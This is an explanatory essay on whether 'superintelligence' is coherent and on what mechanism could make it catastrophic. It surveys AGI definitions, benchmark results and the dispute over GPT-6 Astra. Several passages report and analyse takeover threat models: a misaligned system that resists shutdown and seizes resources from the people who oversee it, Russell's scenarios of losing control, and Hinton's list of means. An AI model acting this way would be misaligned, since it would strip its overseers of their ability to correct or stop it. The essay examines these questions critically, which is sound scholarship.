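# Is superintelligence a coherent concept, and by what mechanism could it be a catastrophic risk?

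## What is being disputed?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Several scientists who built modern AI argue that such a system could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Critics doubt this because, they argue, nobody has clearly defined words like "superintelligence". They also argue that nobody has shown how the catastrophe would happen, whereas how a nuclear war or a pandemic kills people is public knowledge.

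AI researchers themselves have compared the risk from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence signed statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside those two risks. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

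The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The single sentence, signed by Hinton, Altman and a former president of Estonia, ranks the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but does not explain how AI could cause extinction. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, mentioned "numerous pathways" to harm in an email to reporters, including AI-made bioweapons. An explanation of how nuclear war kills people starts with warheads, and an explanation of how pandemics do starts with a pathogen that passes from person to person. It is much less obvious where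 an explanation for AI should start.

The objection about meaning and the objection about causes are separate, though people often conflate them, and either can succeed while the other fails. Even if "superintelligence" is hopelessly vague, some dangers remain because they can be described without the word. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) recounts a scenario from the research organisation RAND in which people create a new pathogen in a laboratory with the help of AI, carry it to several places and let it spread. Humans direct the attack throughout, and the AI only needs to be good at biology.

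Even if everyone accepted a precise definition of superintelligence, such as a system that outperforms every human at every cognitive task, a critic could still ask how such a system would kill anyone. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without hurting them.

Other doubts belong under neither heading. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes, wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". Her claim is a forecast, which makes sense only if the word "superintelligence" means something. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments tempt the leading companies because such arguments help them recruit. He may be right, but while a motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, it doesn't show whether the claim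 is false.

### The machine and the outcome

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, as defined above, goes far beyond that. People dispute the threshold for each, and everyday usage is even looser. The Associated Press article carried by CityNews treats the two terms as synonyms, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes AGI as a precursor to superintelligence.

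An exchange in November 2026 gave some support to the objection about meaning. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Common Dreams called the claim unverified, but the Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that the work had passed several computer checks and cited *Scientific American* as saying that independent mathematicians think the proof is almost certainly valid.

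Elon Musk took the result as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). LeCun disputed whether the word applied but did not contest the mathematics.

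The terms for the outcome need equally careful definition. Extinction means that no humans survive. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, for example because people have irreversibly lost power. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down AI systems. It might be temporary, and it might not harm anyone at first. Axios notes that people who quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability of disaster, may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

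How much a proponent has to explain depends on which of these outcomes they assert. An account of extinction has to explain how everyone dies, including people on remote islands and in submarines. An account of loss of control doesn't require any deaths, but it has to explain why the people with access to the off switch don't use it, or why it no longer works when they do. If the loss is supposed to be permanent, the account also has to explain why nobody regains control in the following decades.

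Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described two versions of losing control in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. In the slow version, office workers teach AI systems to do their jobs, companies and governments do the same at every level, people lose their skills through disuse, and eventually nobody can take the work back. Each step resembles something that already happens, and the sequence ends with people surrendering control rather than with mass death.

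In the fast version, powerful machines come to regard humans as a threat and destroy them. Russell suggested that they might block the sun's radiation for a few days or strip the oxygen from the atmosphere. Either would cause extinction, but these examples include no method for doing it. The other version explains more but leads to a less severe outcome, so a debate that doesn't keep the two separate will make the evidence for extinction look stronger than it is.

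Probabilities are hard to compare for the same reason. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, put the chance that people lose control well above 50 per cent over the next few decades if an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots goes ahead. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports both figures. They differ in outcome, period and conditions, so one person could hold both without contradiction. Neither comes from a model that anyone could check. Hinton, who has himself given an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

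### What counts as a mechanism

A mechanism is a set of parts and activities, organised so that given starting conditions lead step by step to an outcome. This simplifies the definition in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which draws on neurobiology and molecular biology. In a toilet cistern, for example, pushing the lever lifts a flap, which lets water out of the tank. A float sinks with the water level and opens a valve, and fresh water flows in until the rising float shuts the valve. The parts are the lever, flap, float and valve, and the activities are lifting, sinking, opening and shutting. Someone who knew only that the tank refills after the lever is pushed would not know the mechanism, because they would be missing the steps in between.

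Machamer and colleagues describe a mechanism as a chain, A → B → C, in which each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can specify an activity, its arrow is missing and the explanation has a gap. They use the word "sketch" for an account that has gaps or "black boxes" whose contents nobody can yet describe. They also distinguish between showing how something could possibly work, how it plausibly works and how it actually works. A critic who asks for "the mechanism" of AI catastrophe might want any of these, and describing a possible route doesn't show that it is plausible.

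One of their historical cases includes both a gap and an error. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the energy supply and the site of assembly, but not how cells put the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in the right order. The following year James Watson proposed that each amino acid fits into a hole of matching shape in a molecule of RNA. His proposal filled this gap and agreed with the evidence then available, but it was wrong. Later work found that the RNA in the cell's protein-making sites varies too little between species to account for such different proteins.

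So something may be possible even if no one can fully explain how it would happen, and a full explanation would not show that it will happen. But the Zamecnik example helps proponents less than they might like, because biochemists already knew that proteins existed and only needed to find out how they were made, whereas there has been no AI-caused extinction to explain.

Superintelligence has never caused a catastrophe, and humanity can go extinct only once. This raises a further problem, because Machamer and colleagues required a mechanism to work in the same way always or for the most part. Many philosophers now use a minimal definition, given in the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), that leaves out regularity to include mechanisms that operate once or irregularly. Under this definition, a catastrophe that happens only once can have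 a mechanism.

It is harder to settle how detailed the explanation must be. Every field stops explaining at some level. Molecular biologists explain in terms of molecules and chemical bonds and rarely go down to quantum physics, because they regard bonds as unproblematic. Critics and proponents of AI risk have no agreed level at which to stop. A proponent may think "the system deceives its overseers" needs no further explanation, while a critic may think it is exactly what needs explaining. Machamer and colleagues also left open whether their analysis extends to social mechanisms, which matters because much of any AI catastrophe would happen through companies, governments and their staff.

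The standard argument for risk starts with AI companies trying to build systems that exceed people at nearly every kind of thinking. They may succeed, but they do not know how to make sure that such a system pursues the aims they intend. It may pursue others, which researchers call misalignment. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running and gains resources, and people who could switch it off or who hold those resources stand in its way. If the system is far more capable than the people who try to stop it, it wins, and they end up dead or powerless.

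This argument is still a sketch, though its steps are in order. The objection about causes applies most strongly to the last step, which goes from "more capable" to "prevails". The first step does little to establish the risk by itself. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes the "superintelligence perspective" as three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. None of these predictions includes harm, so someone could accept all three and expect a golden age.

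### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger backed him with the estimate quoted above. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The press covered these statements as a single warning, though Hubinger spoke of extinction and Christiano spoke of loss of control.

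Hinton came closest to describing the means. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, design "very nasty" biological and computer viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks. He said there were "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". This list of weapons leaves out how a system would come to want to get rid of people, and how any of the weapons would reach everyone. Coxon conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and said he needed to work on it.

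Sceptics answered within weeks. The science writer Philip Ball pointed out that the claims were years old and had become news because a junior researcher resigned. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he contends that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction on public debate. However, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is evidence of unease, but respondents may want a slowdown because they fear any of the outcomes above, or something milder.

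The next warning came from Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports his argument that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann proof was, so AI systems can soon automate it and go on to improve themselves. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over unconstrained self-improvement, or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

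Both objections apply to that last phrase. "1000x smarter" assumes a scale on which intelligence can be measured in multiples, and Wang named none. With "hard to imagine," he admitted that there is no known way to keep control. That is a serious admission from someone in his position, but it doesn't explain how people would lose control.

Legislators may need a definition of superintelligence before scientists have one. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying it. To enforce the ban, a court would have to decide what counts as superintelligence.

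Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October, criticized the psychologist's public writing on AI after Pinker had given his reasons for thinking that it might not be so dangerous. Pinker (2026) returned to the topic at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose subtitle distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom".

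## How have AGI and superintelligence been defined?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones.

The usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system, even if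 no member is smarter than a person. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees, a gap that extra speed alone would not close.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement in October 2025 that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

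These three definitions differ in borderline cases. A machine that outdid everyone at everything except poetry would fail Good's test and probably pass the other two. Good also compares the machine with one very clever person at a time, while the institute's "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The second reading is much harder to meet, because a system could beat every living biologist individually and still achieve less than the whole profession. All three definitions require breadth, so the Riemann proof that led Musk to announce superintelligence in November would not be enough by itself.

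### Intelligence as a formula

*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), traces the term AGI to an article on military technology that the physicist Mark Gubrud published in 1997 and almost nobody noticed. In about 2001, researchers who disliked hearing spam filters called "artificial intelligence" needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities. Shane Legg, who had just finished his master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

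In 2007 Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, published a mathematical definition of intelligence. They had already collected about 70 definitions by other people and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that observes and acts. They turned the sentence into this formula:

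$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that gives the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.
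- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment in E.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The term 2 to the power of −K(μ) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The same score therefore counts about a thousand times as much in the first environment as in the second. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

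The formula does not mention people, so "human level" is one value of Υ among others, and nobody knows what that value is. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a human or a machine, because no program can compute K for every environment. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Whether a single number can capture intelligence is a separate dispute.

### Learning instead of skill

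In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old. He argued against using skill itself as the measure because developers can make a system excellent at almost any fixed task, by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, without making it any better at the next one. If two people with the same prior knowledge become equally good at chess, one in a month and the other in ten years, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though they would score the same on a test of skill.

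Chollet later built a series of puzzle tests, ARC-AGI, and co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### A grid and an exam

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid with one axis that separates narrow systems from general ones and another that grades performance. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A chess engine is superhuman and narrow. Morris and colleagues call a system that is both superhuman and general "artificial superintelligence", so AGI and superintelligence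 are in the same column. They put ChatGPT in the "Emerging AGI" cell and left every higher cell in the general column empty.

Breadth and level of ability are easy to confuse. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at a test, and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Bengio and Tegmark as well as Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about current AI. They base the test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of results from ability tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. According to *A minimal dynamical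 model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and build ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
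| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total while still scoring zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple total lets strength in one ability hide a complete failure in another. He recalculated the scores using a range of averages that penalise weak spots increasingly heavily, then took the mean of the results. GPT-5 dropped from 58 per cent (he used a slightly different figure) to 24 per cent, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. Some of these averages fall to zero if any score is zero, so he replaced zeros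 with a tiny positive number, and the exact results depend partly on that number. His measure makes AGI look further away but doesn't change what qualifies, because a system with full marks in every ability scores 100 per cent on any of his averages.

### Economic definitions

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition had commercial consequences for several years, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors,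 about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new terms of April 2026 make OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

The profit test and the Charter could easily give different answers. A company might earn 100 billion dollars from a modest system with a billion subscribers, or earn nothing from a far more capable one that it gives away. The Charter's definition also depends on facts about the economy. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable varies with wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticises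 the priority the Charter gives to economic value for similar reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave the economy out of their definition and say that their score does not directly predict automation.

OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. The main definitions answer her questions differently:

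| Definition | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever |
| Bostrom | Performance in virtually all domains of interest | Humans, by a wide margin |
| Future of Life Institute | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Nobody |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency at learning new skills | Humans in general |
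| Morris and colleagues | Performance on a wide range of tasks | Percentiles of skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult |
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | Humans in general |

### GPT-6 Astra under four definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

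**OpenAI's Charter.** The evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra meets the Charter's test is incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work on which the previous model scored 18.1 per cent, and 40.9 per cent on the company's internal data science tasks. Its table compares Astra only with other AI models, but the Charter requires a comparison with human workers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra improved on long knowledge-work tasks but did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic importance. Benchmarks also test tasks separately, whereas a job involves many at once. 虎嗅网 describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that lost 62,000 dollars in its first four months, partly because the system fell behind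 on the rent and approved staff leave too freely. That system started work before Astra's release, so the case is little evidence about Astra, but it is closer to the Charter's test than a spreadsheet exercise is.

**ARC Prize's definition.** Astra did best here, although its score depended on the set-up. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one "harness" (the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use) and 99.9 per cent with another.

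The first is ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The model can write notes to itself and carry them forward, but it has to choose what to record. The second uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Memory seems to matter more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness, far above its best result in the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for the previous model in July.

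Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is the right one to compare with its predecessor's 7.8 per cent, because both came from the standard harness. OpenAI's launch table instead compared the 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which exaggerated an already very large improvement. The higher score is more informative about what people can get Astra to do, since any developer can use the same features, but it measures the model together with its software. TNW notes that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, so anyone who regards 99.9 per cent as proof of AGI would have to consider whether Opus 5 is AGI too.

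Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence of efficient learning within the games. The comparison doesn't account for what Astra absorbed in training, which is prior knowledge under Chollet's definition, although the games are built to need very little of it. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

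**Hendrycks and colleagues' exam.** Astra almost certainly fails this exam. The published table ends with GPT-5, but it shows which improvements would raise Astra's score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra gains nothing from its 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. It would gain a lot from marks for storing long-term memories. In the ARC games, Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and plans, but 虎嗅网 reports that it discarded the notation afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks. OpenAI offers a feature that lets Astra keep searchable notes during long programming projects, but these probably would not earn the marks, because Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to detect the underlying ability rather than workarounds. With zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else, Astra would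 get 90 per cent.

**The *Levels of AGI* grid.** Astra counts as AGI on this grid, but only because the lowest grade, "Emerging AGI", is so easy to reach. ChatGPT reached it in 2023, and Astra is much more capable. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, most people had previously used "AGI" to mean what the grid calls "Competent AGI". That grade requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Astra far exceeds that level in mathematics but may fall short elsewhere, and nobody has published its percentiles across a wide enough range of tasks to settle whether it qualifies.

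### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, agreed with Brockman and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, though he had not yet found any examples. He added that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems.

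Some of the disagreement is about what "general" requires. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks machines reached AGI years ago, when language models began to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued this in 2023, so Astra does not change his view. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet. His standard is close to Chollet's, but he applies it to training, where Astra looks very inefficient. Ben Goertzel, another early promoter of the idea, has used Astra and says it does only things he could do himself, but faster. If that held for everything Goertzel can do, Astra might count as a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but Goertzel also finds that it lacks a creative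 spark.

Brockman's claim was weaker than the headlines suggested. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Until the April agreement, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

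Aguilera Briones expects that better machines will not end the dispute over whether AGI has arrived, because people are measuring different things. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. He did all the scoring himself, and nobody has independently repeated it. 虎嗅网 argues that the dispute is itself evidence that AGI has not arrived, since people would stop disagreeing if it had, but that would follow only if they all meant the same thing by AGI.

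In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick uses AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people and, as he admits, most actual jobs. He calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. He writes that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

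## Is intelligence one thing that a machine could have more of?

The people who argued about Astra agreed that a machine can be more or less intelligent, but some critics reject that. They argue that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "more intelligent than humans" and "superintelligence" have no definite meaning.

Critics often call superintelligence incoherent on evidence that the word is only vague or contested. "Tall" is vague, because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. "Fair" is contested, because competent speakers care about different things and apply the word by different standards. "The largest prime number" is incoherent, because no such number could exist. People use vague and contested words well enough, so only incoherence would be a reason to stop talking about superintelligence.

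### One ladder or many abilities

The best-known version of the objection is Kevin Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, says people usually picture intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the low rungs, people higher up and machines about to climb past them. Biologists stopped picturing evolution this way long ago. Cockroaches and people both come from three billion years of unbroken reproduction, and neither is "more evolved". Kelly thinks minds can't be ranked on a single scale either. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions.

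Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more precise in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They imagine someone who sorts all thinking into types of task, decides how much each type matters, tests a machine on all of them and combines the results into one score, such as 3.56. Someone else could weight the tasks just as reasonably and get a very different score, and no fact about the machine would show who was right. Penalties for serious weaknesses, like the ones Fourati applied to GPT-5, don't solve this, because the size of the penalty is another choice.

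Critics object most to the phrase "human-level". The standard shifts, as it did when people stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of intellect once computers had mastered it. It also favours the talents of one species, which learns languages easily but has a tiny working memory and does arithmetic slowly. IQ tests don't solve these problems. Language models already score above the human average on some of them, but a high score shows only that a system is good at that kind of puzzle.

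This is a good case that "human-level intelligence" is vague and that any single score is partly arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't go as far as Kelly. They still use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and they treat it as a matter of degree in many dimensions.

### Better at everything

Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. These are separate skills, but every major-league center fielder is vastly better at the position than the reply's author because he is far better at every one of those skills.

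The invented scores below show when this kind of comparison works. Suppose thinking consists of three abilities. The top row gives the highest score any human has reached on each. Machine J is brilliant but has one severe weakness, while Machine D beats the human record on all three.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 45%, 10% and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
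| Best human | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| J | 99 | 40 | 95 | 78.0 | 91.3 |
| D | 95 | 90 | 92 | 92.3 | 93.2 |

With equal weights J scores below the human record, but if ability 2 counts for only a tenth of the total, J scores above it. J is below the record whenever ability 2 has more than 20 per cent of the weight and above it whenever ability 2 has less than about 18 per cent. So we can't say whether J is above human level until someone chooses the weights. D leads on every ability, which economists call dominance, so it is ahead by 5 to 10 points whatever the weights.

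Dominance ranks only some pairs. D does not dominate J, for example, because J is ahead on abilities 1 and 3. Kelly is therefore right that minds can't all be placed on a single ladder. Dominance also shows which mind is ahead but not by how much, so the table can't justify Wang's phrase "1000x smarter", or even the "greatly exceeds" in Bostrom's definition. Justifying either would require a meaningful scale within each ability, such as the share of games won or the time needed to finish a job.

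A machine could also become superhuman without ever being recognisably "human-level". If J's developers raised ability 2 from 40 to 81, J would go straight from a lopsided specialist to a machine that beats every person at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect real systems to look like J for some time. They call this "strange intelligence", meaning that it is superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. LeCun complained in November that a superintelligence that can't drive is a strange one, and such a machine would be like J.

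Kelly himself relies on the idea of dominance when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction could turn out true or false, so the idea can't be meaningless.

### Do abilities rise together?

Kelly bases the forecast on trade-offs. Engineers can't optimise everything at once. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs adequately but none very well. He points out that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. If minds face the same trade-offs, there will be many Js and no D.

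Evidence from people, however, suggests that mental abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across almost every kind of mental test. Psychologists summarise it with a single "general factor", or *g*, which typically accounts for somewhat less than half of the differences between people's scores. People who are good with words don't tend to be bad with shapes, as they would if one skill came at the expense of the other. But *g* describes differences between people, so it doesn't show that one thing in each brain produces all the abilities. The pattern also need not hold for other kinds of mind, since a chess program can beat every human player without being able to use language.

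Large AI models show something similar. On the ten-ability exam of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so no weighting of the abilities could put GPT-4 ahead. Models that do well on one benchmark also usually do well on others, and the AI research organisation Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, and Epoch chooses the numbers so that the gap between them predicts the model's score as closely as possible. Without the pattern, one number per model would predict very little.

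Part of the reason is that newer models tend to get more computing power and more data, and their developers train them on many subjects at once. A trade-off forces a loss somewhere only if the total budget is fixed, and AI companies have kept raising theirs. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Astra doing worse than its predecessor on the economically weighted benchmark.

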